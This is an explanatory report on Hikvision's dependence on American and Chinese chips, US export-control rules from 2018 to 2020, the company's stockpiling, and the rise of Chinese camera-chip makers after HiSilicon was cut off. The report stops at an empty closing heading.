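# Hikvision's chip supply and its response to US export controls

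## Which chips Hikvision used and which were American, up to 2018

Hikvision (Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology) is a Chinese company that makes surveillance cameras, video recorders and the software that manages them. The research firm IHS ranked it first in the world video surveillance market for the seventh year running, with a 22.6% share, according to Hikvision's *2018 年年度报告摘要* (2019), the summary of its annual report. Hikvision's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists revenue of 49.84 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) and net profit of 11.35 billion yuan for the year. The Chinese state is its biggest owner through China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of defence electronics that held 40% of the company in 2019, according to TechNode's *US sanctions to not have long term impact says Hikvision executives* (2019). CETC controls its shares through two subsidiaries,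 and Hikvision's chairman, Chen Zongnian, was also the Communist Party secretary of one and the head of the other, according to *Hikvision, Corporate Governance, and the Risks of Chinese Technology*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

In October 2019 the United States restricted sales of American goods to Hikvision. How much this could hurt the company depended on which of its chips were American and how easily it could replace them.

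Chips can process a video image in up to three places: the camera, a recorder or server near the camera, and a data centre. Hikvision's *2019 年年度报告摘要* (2020) describes these levels in the company's "AI Cloud" design of October 2017. Its "edge nodes" capture data and do some processing on the spot, its "edge domains" gather, store and analyse the data, and its "cloud centre" combines the data with other records. *AI The Foundation of the Smart City*, a set of sales slides from the American chip designer Nvidia, shows a similar layout and adds a distinction that matters for the chips, between training and inference. Training, in which a neural network learns from large numbers of example images, happens in the data centre. Inference, in which the finished network classifies new images, can happen in any of the three places.

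### In the camera

A camera's image sensor measures light, and a system-on-chip (SoC) turns the sensor's readings into video. The SoC combines the camera's processor, image processing, video compression and often AI circuits on one chip. Every network camera needs such a chip because uncompressed video would overload an ordinary network connection.

Manufacturers rarely disclose which SoC a camera uses, and the surest way to find out is to open it. *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips*, an article by the surveillance-industry research company IPVM, reports a teardown of a 1080p Hikvision camera, the DS-2CD2725FWD-I. IPVM found an S3LM, a 2015 SoC from the American firm Ambarella, under the main board. This identifies the chip in that model only, and the article notes that many other Hikvision cameras ran on chips from HiSilicon, the chip subsidiary of the Chinese telecoms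 company Huawei.

HiSilicon was Hikvision's main chip supplier. *海康威视的产品结构及供应链研究* (徐, 胡叶 and 郑, 2019), by analysts at the Chinese broker CITIC Securities, examines Hikvision's products part by part. According to figures it reproduces, HiSilicon had 62% of the Chinese market for network-camera SoCs in 2016, Ambarella 8% and Texas Instruments 7%.

Ambarella probably depended on Hikvision more than the reverse. In May 2019, a Morgan Stanley analyst put Hikvision's share of Ambarella's revenue in the "high teens" in percentage terms, according to The Motley Fool's *Ambarella's Investors Shouldn't Be Surprised by Its Latest Crisis in China*. Hikvision seems to have used Ambarella's chips mostly in better cameras for foreign customers. In August 2018, Congress barred US government agencies from buying Hikvision equipment. Ambarella later told investors that orders had dropped, especially for the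 high-end models that Hikvision usually exported, according to IPVM's *Huawei Effect Threatens China's Spy-Tech Champion*, the text of a December 2018 Bloomberg Opinion column.

AI cameras also needed a chip that could do the many multiplications a neural network requires for each frame, using little power and no fan. In October 2016 the chip company Movidius announced that its Myriad 2, a processor for computer vision, would go into a new line of Hikvision cameras. The listed uses included telling car models apart, spotting intruders and suspicious bags, and checking seat belts. Movidius (2016) claimed "up to 99% accuracy" for Hikvision's analytics but described no test, so the figure is best read as advertising. It is more credible that cameras could now do on board what had previously required a remote server. Intel completed its purchase of Movidius in November 2016. In Intel (2017),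 an announcement about the rival camera maker Dahua, the head of Movidius said the chip drew less than one watt.

### In the recorder and the local server

The camera sends compressed video to a network video recorder, which stores and sometimes analyses the streams of many cameras. HiSilicon supplied most of the main chips for these recorders too, with some from Texas Instruments, Marvell and the European firm STMicroelectronics, according to 徐 and colleagues. Some recorders used Intel processors, according to *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua*, IPVM's survey of Hikvision's American suppliers.

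Hikvision relied much more on American companies for storage. A Western Digital representative told IPVM that the company's drives went into "the majority" of Hikvision's recorders, and Seagate also supplied its SkyHawk surveillance drives. Drives were optional, and only about 10% of recorders shipped with one in 2016, but 徐 and colleagues put that year's drive sales at 3.2 billion yuan, roughly a tenth of Hikvision's revenue, though a much smaller part of its profit.

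Analysing dozens of streams at once takes more computing power than a recorder's SoC provides. Nvidia sold two products for this, both based on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Jetson is a small module for use inside a device, and the Tesla P4 is a card that slots into a server. Security World's *NVIDIA And HIKVISION Unveil Smart Binocular Video Recorder* reported that the two companies jointly launched a recorder with a two-lensed camera and a Jetson TX1 module. IPVM, citing an Nvidia blog post, lists P4 servers and Jetson modules among the equipment Hikvision used for "smart city" projects. NVIDIA (2017) named Hikvision as a partner when it launched Metropolis, its package of hardware and software for city video.

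The servers that held these cards had ordinary central processors too, and those came mainly from Intel.

### In the data centre

Hikvision trained its models on Nvidia hardware. It was among the first Chinese users of the DGX-1, a machine that links eight data-centre GPUs for training neural networks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

Hikvision needed a new SoC for every camera it sold, but it needed the DGX-1 only to train models. It could copy a trained model into any number of cameras and servers, provided its engineers adapted it to the chips there. Losing access to new GPUs would therefore slow development of the next generation of models, but existing models would still work. Without new SoCs, Hikvision would have to stop making cameras once its stocks ran out.

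### Which parts Hikvision could replace

The CITIC study is the most detailed public account of substitutes from the period. It is dated 23 May 2019, shortly after Hikvision's share price fell almost 10% on news of possible sanctions. CITIC was advising clients to buy the shares, so the study is probably somewhat optimistic. The table gives the study's view of each part except the last, which the study does not cover separately.

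| Part | Main American suppliers | Substitutes in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera SoC | Ambarella, Texas Instruments | HiSilicon, already the main supplier |
| Power-management chip | Texas Instruments | Infineon and STMicroelectronics; two Chinese firms catching up |
| AI chip in the camera | Nvidia (Jetson) | SoCs from HiSilicon and Cambricon |
| Recorder SoC | Texas Instruments, Marvell | HiSilicon, already the main supplier |
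| Hard drive | Western Digital, Seagate | Solid-state drives, at a higher cost |
| Server processor | Intel | Zhaoxin and Hygon, with lower performance; Huawei's Kunpeng 920, on a different architecture |
| Training machine | Nvidia (DGX-1) | No close equivalent |

The study makes a convincing case that Hikvision could build cameras without American chips. It compares Ambarella's A5s with a Texas Instruments chip and HiSilicon's Hi3516. All three combine an Arm processor with video-compression circuits and compress 1080p video at 30 frames a second. HiSilicon's has the fastest processor, at 800 MHz against 528 MHz for Ambarella's. IPVM, which was not recommending shares, also judged that network cameras "can generally be made without US core components". But many of the substitutes the study lists come from HiSilicon, so Hikvision could do without Ambarella only as long as it could buy from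 HiSilicon.

Servers were harder to switch to Chinese chips because Hikvision's ran on x86, the instruction set of Intel's processors, and software written for x86 needs rework before it runs on an Arm chip such as the Kunpeng. Zhaoxin and Hygon made x86 processors under licences from VIA and AMD, but 徐 and colleagues conceded that these performed worse than those of the big foreign makers. They expected a forced switch to lower performance and raise costs, but not to halt Hikvision's business.

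They suggested that, as a last resort, Hikvision could let customers or third parties buy the American parts while it supplied only the related software and services. Sales of plain hardware, mostly cameras, made up about 40% of revenue and would hardly be affected. Complete systems, which combine cameras, recorders, servers and software, brought in roughly 50% of revenue and were the exposed part of the business.

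American chips had the fewest alternatives in training models. According to the study, HiSilicon's Ascend 310 had some ability to train models, but its speed was 8 to 16 trillion operations a second. The first DGX-1 had a peak speed of about 170 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and about 85 trillion with the 32-bit numbers then usual for training. William Carter and William Crumpler wrote in CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* that China had put comparatively little effort into replacing advanced American processors and GPUs. CAND's *After Huawei, U.S. could blacklist Chinese surveillance tech firm* reported in May 2019 that Rex Wu, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, thought Hikvision might get GPUs through local distributors. Whether that would be legal depends on American export rules.

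### What American export rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls on commercial goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Entity List names organisations that may receive items covered by those rules only if the seller first obtains a licence. BIS created the list in 1997 to counter the spread of weapons of mass destruction and later used it much more widely. BIS can still grant licences, so a listing is not in itself an embargo, as CSIS stresses. Whether BIS grants one depends largely on its policy for deciding applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

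The licence requirement applies only to items "subject to the EAR". Broadly, an item falls into this class in one of four ways:

- It is in the United States, even if only passing through on its way between two other countries.
- It is of American origin, wherever in the world it now is.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled American content.
- It is foreign-made, but from certain American technology or with certain American-designed equipment.

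An American-made GPU is still subject to US export controls when it is in a Shanghai warehouse. A distributor who knowingly sold it to a company on the Entity List without a licence would break the rules, so Wu's route would work only if the distributor acted unknowingly or evaded the controls.

The third item on the list is the de minimis rule. For most goods going to China the threshold is 25% of the product's value, and the count includes only American parts and software that would themselves need a licence for China. Take an invented example. A factory in Taiwan makes a camera SoC that sells for $8. Loaded on the chip is American software of a controlled type, worth $1.20. The controlled share is

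$1.20 ÷ $8.00 = 15%.

That share is below 25%, so the de minimis rule does not bring the chip under the EAR. If no other rule does either, the factory can ship it to a company on the Entity List without a licence from BIS. If the software had been worth $2.40, the share would have been 30% and the factory would have needed a licence. The designer's nationality does not affect this calculation. Many American chip firms, including Ambarella, are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay another company, called a foundry, to make them. A chip from an American designer can therefore fall outside the rules if a foreign foundry makes it and it never enters the United States.

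The sum also excludes the American software that engineers used to design the chip and the American machines in the factory. The foreign direct product rule, the fourth item, covers those. In 2018 the general form of that rule applied to a foreign-made product only if national-security controls covered both the product and the American technology behind it or behind the plant that made it. An ordinary camera SoC did not meet that test.

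### Two forecasts from 2018

On an earnings call in April 2018, Hikvision said it "should be OK if we cannot buy anything from the U.S.", because surveillance equipment needs far fewer components than smartphones or telecoms gear. Accounts differ on who said this, but it was more likely the vice-president, Huang Fanghong, than the chief executive, Hu Yangzhong. Coda Story attributes the line to the chief executive, while PYMNTS's *US Bans Chinese Facial Recognition Tech*, which summarises a Financial Times report of November 2018, names Huang. Biometric Update's *Hikvision facing potential disruption from U.S. component ban* also names Huang as the person who denied that the company depended on American suppliers.

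The Financial Times was more pessimistic in that November report. It wrote that a ban on American components "could be crippling" because US companies supplied the core parts of Hikvision's most advanced products, including the chips in its smart cameras and the hardware that stored high-definition footage. Caixin Global's *Monday Tech Briefing* (2018) carried the passage on 19 November. By then, Hikvision's shares had fallen 37% from their high for the year.

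The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper was describing the top of the product range and Huang the company as a whole. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated that without any American parts, 10% of revenue would be at "high risk" because no other supplier existed, and another 10 to 12% at "medium risk" because the alternatives were poor, according to the Bloomberg column that IPVM reproduced. On 2018 revenue, that is about 5 billion yuan at high risk and 5 to 6 billion at medium risk. The column singled out industrial cameras, which relied on chips from Intel and the American firm Xilinx, and central control equipment, which used parts from Intel and AMD. On this estimate, close to four-fifths of sales would have been fairly safe, which supports Huang on the company's survival. But a fifth of revenue is a lot to have at risk, and the AI products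 Hikvision was counting on for growth relied more on American chips than the plain cameras did.

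## Stockpiling and the Entity List rule, 2018 to early 2020

Hikvision had more than a year's notice that it might lose its American suppliers. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and soon reversed them, which showed how suddenly a ban could be imposed. Press reports of possible sanctions on Hikvision began that September, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Lobbying Against And Preparing For Potential US Sanctions*. Bryan Lanza, who had lobbied for ZTE the year before, lobbied for Hikvision on Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where its cameras had become a human rights issue.

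The threat became much more concrete in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. Days later, the New York Times reported that the White House might cut Hikvision off from American components in the same way and would decide within weeks, according to Bloomberg News' *China Surveillance Giant Hikvision Tanks on U.S. Ban Report* (2019). The decision took about twenty weeks, and Hikvision used that time to buy parts. Huawei had set the example, holding twelve months' worth of American parts when it was listed, according to reports cited by IPVM.

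### What Hikvision stockpiled

Hikvision's accounts suggest that the stockpiling began in earnest only after Huawei's listing. Its inventory was worth 5.73 billion yuan at the end of 2018. At the end of March 2019 it was still just under 6 billion, according to a supply-chain study by 徐 and colleagues. It had reached 8.61 billion by the end of June, so almost all of the first-half increase came in the second quarter.

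Hikvision's *2019 Interim Report* (2019) divides the inventory by stage of production. The values below are in billions of yuan, after write-downs for stock that had lost value.

| Type of inventory | End of 2018 | End of June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials, including components | 1.55 | 2.99 | +93% |
| Work in progress | 0.42 | 0.50 | +21% |
| Finished goods | 3.55 | 4.73 | +33% |
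| Construction work not yet billed | 0.20 | 0.39 | +90% |
| Total | 5.73 | 8.61 | +50% |

Components accounted for half of the increase and finished goods for about two-fifths. The finished goods were also a reserve of chips, because the cameras already contained them.

In the interim report, Hikvision attributed the rise to growing sales and production. That can explain only a small part of it, since revenue grew by 14.6% in the half-year while component stocks almost doubled. Huang Fanghong, the board secretary, was franker with investors on 20 July, calling the extra stock "a safe approach" because sanctions could arrive overnight, according to Dai in *Chinese surveillance giant Hikvision stockpiles crucial parts*. Huang said other suppliers could step in, but switching to them and organising production there would take time. On this account, Hikvision meant the stock to last until replacements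 arrived.

The buying continued through the summer. Hikvision's third-quarter report put inventory at 9.84 billion yuan on 30 September, 72% more than in January. That would last about 107 days at the third quarter's rate of costs. 徐 and colleagues calculated an average of about 70 days for 2018, so the company had added roughly five weeks of inventory across its whole business. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 107 days are based on stock on a single day and the 70 days on an average over the year.

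Stockpiling tied up a lot of cash. Operations brought in 124 million yuan in the first nine months of 2019, down 95% from 2.65 billion a year earlier, and Hikvision attributed the drop to stockpiling. That was probably only part of the cause, because the amount customers owed the company also rose by 5.6 billion yuan, more than the 4.1 billion increase in inventory. Hikvision could afford the stockpile. It still had 21 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, and write-downs on components, one of the usual costs of stockpiling electronics, had reached only 31 million yuan by June.

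These figures do not show how long Hikvision could have kept going without American parts, because they do not separate American chips from screws, lenses and Chinese chips. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Dahua, Hikvision's closest Chinese rival, said in October that North American components made up about 10% of its costs, according to 胡剑 and 刘叶 (2019), analysts at the Chinese broker Huatai Securities. Suppose the share was the same at Hikvision. Its sales cost it 12.84 billion yuan in the first half of the year, so it would have used about 1.28 billion yuan of American parts in six months. Its stock of components grew by 1.44 billion. If all the extra components were American, they would have lasted

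1.44 ÷ 1.28 × 6 months ≈ 6.7 months.

If only a tenth of the stockpiled parts were American, the American parts would have lasted about three weeks. The published accounts fit either case. They also give little information about the parts that mattered most, because even several years' supply of a cheap chip with no substitute would barely change a total of 3 billion yuan.

### The rule of 9 October 2019

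The Commerce Department announced the listing on 7 October, and it took effect two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 28 organisations. Twenty are police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional public security bureau and a police college. The other eight are companies, among them Hikvision, Dahua and the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

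The stated reason was repression in Xinjiang. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, found the organisations "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It cited mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance, and accused the police bodies of taking part in these abuses and the companies of "enabling" them. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time BIS had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR.

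The rule gives no evidence on individual companies, but Hikvision's own accounts show that it did more in Xinjiang than sell equipment to distributors. IPVM had already disputed the company's claim to be merely a "product supplier" there. The notes to Hikvision's interim report list bank loans secured on its rights in public-private partnerships, under which it built and ran surveillance systems for local governments. Five of these projects were in Xinjiang, four of them in the counties of Luopu, Moyu, Pishan and Yutian and one in the regional capital, Urumqi. The loans on them came to 746 million yuan, and some ran until 2035 or 2040.

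The rule has four main parts:

- **Licence requirement.** Anyone who wants to send Hikvision an item subject to the EAR needs a licence. This covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. It applies whether Hikvision is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user.
- **No exceptions.** The EAR contain standing exceptions that let some goods travel without a licence. None of them applies to the listed organisations.
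- **Presumption of denial.** BIS considers applications case by case for a few narrow categories, such as protective equipment against chemical or biological agents. The presumption covers everything else, including processors and GPUs.
- **Goods in transit.** Shipments already aboard a carrier on their way to a port of export on 9 October, under a real order, could proceed under the old rules.

The exemption for goods in transit cannot have mattered much, since exporters had only two days between the announcement and the deadline. Hikvision benefited far more from the rule applying only to new shipments, which left it free to use the parts already in its warehouses. The rule also didn't stop Hikvision from selling cameras in the United States, as 胡剑 and 刘叶 pointed out to their clients.

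A listing is also hard to undo. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep Hikvision on the list.

Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (quoted in Surfaro, 2019, *Impact Expected From Commerce Department's Rules on Largest Chinese Video Surveillance*). The licence requirement was narrower than this aim because it applied only to items subject to the EAR.

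### What Hikvision told investors that week

Hikvision expected a "limited and short-term" effect on its business, according to Han (2019), in *New Chinese Entries on U.S. Blacklist Say Impact Is Manageable*. On 9 October it held a conference call for investors, which two Chinese brokers summarised the next day. Over more than a year, the company said, it had gone through all its American parts and sorted them:

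- It had replaced most of them with equivalents from other suppliers.
- A small number had no direct equivalent. For these it had redesigned the product so that it did much the same job without the part.
- For a very few it had found no answer yet, and it had stockpiled them to gain time.

This version appears in *短期影响有限，长期成长无忧* (roughly, "limited impact in the short term, no worries for long-term growth", 2019), one of the two broker notes. 胡剑 and 刘叶 add that Hikvision left customers to buy some irreplaceable parts themselves, which CITIC's analysts had suggested in May as a last resort.

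That route was probably lawful in many cases. If a city government bought its own Intel servers and ran Hikvision's software on them, nobody had sent Hikvision an American item. But the rule also covered Hikvision as an intermediary, so the servers could not pass through the company. The Xinjiang police could not use this route because they were on the Entity List too.

Hikvision also told investors that it needed American suppliers very little for specialised surveillance parts, such as lenses and the main control chips of cameras, but more for general-purpose chips. It said even this dependence was falling as Chinese SoCs took over work that had previously needed a GPU or another separate processor. 胡剑 and 刘叶, however, described reliance on foreign GPUs and central processors as still fairly high.

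In these accounts, Hikvision neither listed parts nor said how many it had replaced. Both notes come from brokers who were optimistic about the industry, and 胡剑 and 刘叶 were recommending the shares. Outside reporting was less favourable. TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that Hikvision had steadily moved to Chinese components but still relied on Intel, ON Semiconductor and Texas Instruments, particularly for higher-end chips. This does not contradict the company's account, because Hikvision could have replaced most of its American parts by number and still depended on the few that ran its servers.

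Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated on 8 October that the ban left as much as 80% of Hikvision's sales unaffected, TechCentral reported. Bernstein's estimate in December 2018 was almost the same. The comparison is loose because the analysts, and probably the methods, were different. Still, the later estimate would probably have been clearly better if a year of replacement work had removed most of the danger.

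In its third-quarter report, published ten days after the rule took effect, Hikvision still expected net profit for 2019 to be 5 to 20% higher than in 2018. It seems to have worried more about losing customers than about getting parts, at least in public. On 21 October, Caixin carried a Bloomberg story headlined *Hikvision Foresees Overseas Customer Losses Amid U.S. Blacklisting* (2019).

### Ambarella and the foreign-made chip

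Ambarella seemed to have the most to lose of any American company. On 12 October The Motley Fool warned that "losing Hikvision and Dahua" would probably end the recovery in Ambarella's sales, which had risen from $47.2 million in the first quarter of its financial year to $56.4 million in the second.

Three days later, Ambarella told American investors in its *Form 8-K* (2019) that the rule would restrict its sales of US-produced SoCs to the listed companies. But it expected to keep shipping them foreign-produced SoCs, which accounted for most of its current revenue from those companies. These included its new computer vision chips, which run neural networks inside the camera. Ambarella therefore expected no significant effect on its current results and left its forecast unchanged.

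Ambarella did not explain its legal reasoning in the notice, but it is fairly clear. An ordinary camera SoC made abroad normally fell outside the EAR as long as it never entered the United States, and Ambarella's foreign-made chips did not need to enter the country because the company's only warehouse was in Hong Kong. Of two chips from the same design team in California, one could therefore need a licence that BIS would almost certainly refuse, while the other needed none.

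This was a large gap for a rule meant to keep American technology out of surveillance in Xinjiang. BIS's restriction depended on where a chip was made, and the chips it didn't cover included those that let a camera pick out faces and people.

Hikvision and Dahua had nevertheless stockpiled chips. IPVM reported that as early as June, Ambarella had told investors that its two largest Chinese customers were "accumulating inventory" in case they ended up on the Entity List. Ambarella's chief financial officer, Casey Eichler, said on the *AMBA Q3 2020 Earnings Call* on 25 November 2019 that by the end of January 2020, the two companies together would have brought forward about $10 million of purchases from the following year. The chief executive, Fermi Wang, stressed that this was an estimate based on customers' feedback and involved a lot of guesswork.

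How long would $10 million of chips last? One analyst estimate put Ambarella's yearly sales to the two companies at about $50 million, which gives

$10 million ÷ $50 million × 52 weeks ≈ 10 weeks.

This calculation is rough because both inputs are uncertain, but the $50 million is plausible. Ambarella's revenue was $212 million over the four quarters to July 2019, and Morgan Stanley's May estimate puts Hikvision's share of that at about $38 million. If sales to the two exceeded $50 million, the stock would have lasted less than ten weeks.

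Ten weeks is short compared with the twelve months reported for Huawei. Dahua also told investors it was building stocks of more than a year for parts it could not replace. The simplest explanation is that Ambarella's chips were replaceable. HiSilicon already supplied most of the camera SoCs in China, so neither Hikvision nor Dahua needed a year's stock of Ambarella's chips.

Ambarella's revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter to $67.9 million in the quarter that ended in October, slightly above the top of its forecast, partly because Chinese customers were restocking. On the same call, seven weeks after the listing, Wang promoted a new EZVIZ video doorbell that used an Ambarella chip. EZVIZ is Hikvision's consumer brand.

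Ambarella's sales to Hikvision in later years are hard to trace. Ambarella sold largely through WT Microelectronics, a Taiwanese distributor that supplied many customers in Asia and accounted for 63% of Ambarella's revenue in that quarter. Ambarella's disclosure of its biggest customers therefore lists the distributor but not the camera makers it supplied.

### Other American suppliers

Like Ambarella, most of Hikvision's American suppliers were still doing business with it in late October while following the export rules, according to a Bloomberg story on TechCentral. Hikvision's executives said the company had also stockpiled enough key parts to keep operating for some time.

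Much less is publicly known about each of Intel, Nvidia, Seagate and Western Digital than about Ambarella. Whether they needed a licence depended on the product. An Intel processor made in an American factory needed one, but a hard drive assembled in Asia might not if, like Ambarella's chips, it passed the de minimis test. A supplier "still doing business" with Hikvision could therefore have been trading normally or selling only a few permitted products.

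The listing changed what Hikvision wanted to buy. Eichler said the listed customers were relieved that Ambarella could still ship, but were "definitely putting a plan together" to move to suppliers outside the United States. Wang said this was Ambarella's biggest worry. He expected Ambarella to keep selling chips for mid-range and high-end export cameras, where its image quality and AI functions were hard to match, but to face many more competitors in cheaper ones.

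Hikvision also spent more on its own engineering. Research and development rose from 7.62% of revenue in 2017 to 8.99% in 2018 and 9.51% in 2019. Hikvision's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) attributes the increase partly to "changes in the external environment". For cameras, however, the obvious alternative to an American SoC was one from HiSilicon, whose parent, Huawei, had been on the Entity List since May 2019.

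## The loss of HiSilicon and the rise of other Chinese camera chips, 2020 to 2026

HiSilicon was already Hikvision's main supplier of camera chips before the 2019 listing, contrary to the common account that Hikvision switched from American chips to HiSilicon's afterward. HiSilicon also dominated the rest of the industry. In early 2019, Bloomberg's *Huawei Is Blocked in U.S., But Its Chips Power Cameras Everywhere* put its chips in about 60% of the world's surveillance cameras. *Opportunities explode in AI SoC for security equipment and devices*, an article by Huang from the Chinese research firm JW Insights, puts HiSilicon's former share at 70% in network cameras and 90% in recorders. These figures are market-wide, and Hikvision has not published its own split between suppliers.

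This made HiSilicon a single point of failure for Hikvision. In May 2020, the United States changed its rules on Huawei, which cut off HiSilicon's production.

### How the 2020 rule stopped HiSilicon's production

HiSilicon is a fabless company. Its engineers designed camera chips with specialised software, mostly from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan made the chips, partly on American machines.

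Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in May 2019 left most of this arrangement unchanged, because chips made in Taiwan usually fell outside the EAR, as Ambarella's did. TSMC could still make HiSilicon's designs and did so for another year.

On 15 May 2020, BIS closed this gap by writing a special version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates, including HiSilicon. A foundry outside the United States now needed a licence to supply a chip if two conditions held:

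- Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed the chip.
- The foundry made it with certain American equipment, or with foreign equipment based on certain American technology.

The share of American content no longer mattered. The foundry making the hypothetical $8 camera chip would have needed a licence even if the American software on it were worth nothing. Moving the work to a Chinese foundry would not have avoided the requirement, because Chinese foundries also used American machines.

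Chips already in production on 15 May could ship until 14 September. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and said it would ship nothing to the company after that date. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, if Huawei was a party to the sale. The extension mattered more for Huawei's phones than for Hikvision's cameras, because the rule already covered HiSilicon's own designs.

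The Huawei rule did far more damage to Hikvision's supply of camera SoCs than Hikvision's own listing had, although it did not mention Hikvision or stop it from using HiSilicon chips it already had. The listing had left Hikvision free to buy from HiSilicon, and even to buy chips made abroad from Ambarella. The Huawei rule took away HiSilicon, which Hikvision and its investors had counted on as the substitute.

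The rule depended on who had designed or was buying the chip, and in 2020 it applied only to Huawei's companies. A foundry that could no longer make a chip for HiSilicon could still use the same machines to make a very similar one for another Chinese designer, who could then sell it to Hikvision.

### The shortage and Hikvision's answer

HiSilicon's share of the market for network-camera SoCs had dropped to about 30% by the end of 2020, according to Huang. Huang describes a severe shortage of SoCs, especially those with strong AI circuits. Other Chinese designers could not meet demand in 2021. TechNode, summarising a Reuters report, puts HiSilicon's share of the world market for surveillance-camera chips at 60% in 2018 and 3.9% in 2021. The share clearly fell, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain because those two figures come from different research firms.

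The Huawei rule was one of several causes. The 2018 law that barred US agencies from buying Hikvision equipment also covered Huawei's, and had already made Western camera makers wary of HiSilicon. Bloomberg reported that the Californian manufacturer Pelco lowered its sales goals for a new camera because it contained HiSilicon parts, and that Ambarella was winning customers from HiSilicon as a result. In 2021 there was also a worldwide shortage of almost every kind of chip.

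Hikvision's public answer was vague. In *How video surveillance companies plan to face HiSilicon ban*, an article apparently from late 2020, vice-president Keen Yao told the trade site asmag.com that Hikvision had never relied on exclusive suppliers when designing products and had been working on alternative sources for significant components since 2018. Yao did not name a replacement chip or say how long Hikvision's stocks would last. Two competitors were more direct in the same article. South Korea's Hanwha Techwin said it would put new chipsets in its recorders, and Taiwan's Vivotek said it would choose different chip suppliers.

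Yao's claim was probably true. Hikvision had been buying from at least one other Chinese designer, Fullhan, since 2011. But a second supplier could not necessarily replace HiSilicon, particularly in recorders, where HiSilicon had held nearly the whole market. Despite the shortage, Hikvision's revenue rose by 10% in 2020 and by 28% in 2021.

### What the other Chinese chips could replace

Four Chinese designers were already selling camera SoCs when HiSilicon lost access to its foundries. According to Huang, SigmaStar, based in Xiamen, had 25% of the network-camera market at the end of 2020, Shanghai's Fullhan had 17% and Beijing's Ingenic had 12%. Huang includes the fourth, Goke Microelectronics, in "others", which together had 15%. Rockchip, Allwinner and Amlogic, better known for chips in tablets and television boxes, then expanded into surveillance.

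They could replace HiSilicon's cheaper chips fairly quickly. Huang lists substitutes from SigmaStar, Fullhan and Rockchip for the Hi3516DV300, a popular HiSilicon camera SoC. Huang also counts chips from Rockchip, Ingenic and the start-up Artosyn as qualified replacements for mid-range and upper-mid-range chips. There were few alternatives to HiSilicon's high-end chips. HiSilicon had offered chips for everything from cheap cameras to powerful recorders, while its rivals had concentrated on low-cost products.

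Some of the cheaper chips may also not have been full substitutes. HiSilicon's Hi3516DV300 had a circuit for neural networks rated at 1 trillion operations a second. One of the listed replacements, Fullhan's FH8856, dates from 2019, and Fullhan introduced a camera SoC with a neural-network circuit only later. That chip, the FH8656, could perform 0.5 trillion operations a second, enough to detect people and faces in a four-megapixel camera. Fullhan's earlier models had to run such analysis on the main processor, which is much less efficient. The FH8856 could therefore probably match the Hi3516DV300 at processing and compressing video, but not at AI.

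By 2026 the newer designs had passed that level, and the gap in AI circuits that HiSilicon left in 2020 had narrowed a great deal. SigmaStar's best camera SoC, the SSC388G, is rated at 3.2 trillion operations a second and can run transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Its recorder chip, the SSR670G, is rated at 8 trillion and handles 32 channels of 1080p video. These are the manufacturer's ratings for its flagship products, and a high rating does not guarantee good results on real footage.

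### Fullhan and its largest customer

Fullhan was one of the clearest winners. Its revenue rose 154% from a year earlier to 718 million yuan in the first half of 2021, and its full-year revenue in 2022 was 2.11 billion yuan.

Most of this money came from one buyer. Fullhan's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus for its planned Hong Kong listing, calls this buyer "Customer A" and describes it as a Shenzhen-listed video-security company from Hangzhou. Both Hikvision and Dahua fit that description, but Customer A is almost certainly Hikvision. Gong Hongjia, an early investor in Hikvision and one of its largest shareholders, holds about 10.5% of Customer A, and Gong's wife, Chen, holds about 1.6%.

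Chen also owns about 13.2% of Fullhan, and the couple both belong to the group of allied shareholders, led by Fullhan's founder, that is its largest owner. Neither helps run Fullhan, and Customer A does not count as a connected party under Hong Kong's listing rules. The two companies therefore share important investors but not a controlling owner, since the Chinese state controls Hikvision through CETC. The shared investors may have helped Fullhan win business, but it is hard to tell how much, because Hikvision would have needed Fullhan's chips after 2020 anyway.

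| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullhan's sales to Customer A (million yuan) | 1,302 | 1,194 | 951 |
| Share of Fullhan's revenue | 71.4% | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| Average price of Fullhan's video-surveillance chips (yuan) | 15.3 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

Fullhan's sales to Customer A fell by 27% between 2023 and 2025. Fullhan attributes the fall partly to the customer's efforts to reduce its inventory, but lower prices could explain all of it, because the average price of Fullhan's surveillance chips fell by 29% over the same period. If Hikvision paid roughly the average price, it bought about as many chips in 2025 as in 2023, so the fall in sales may not mean that it was moving to other suppliers.

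Prices fell because the shortage had given way to an excess of suppliers. Dozens of Chinese manufacturers have entered the market since 2025, according to Fullhan, and large customers used their bargaining power to push prices down. Five years after losing its main source of camera chips, Hikvision could make its suppliers compete on price.

### Who leads the market

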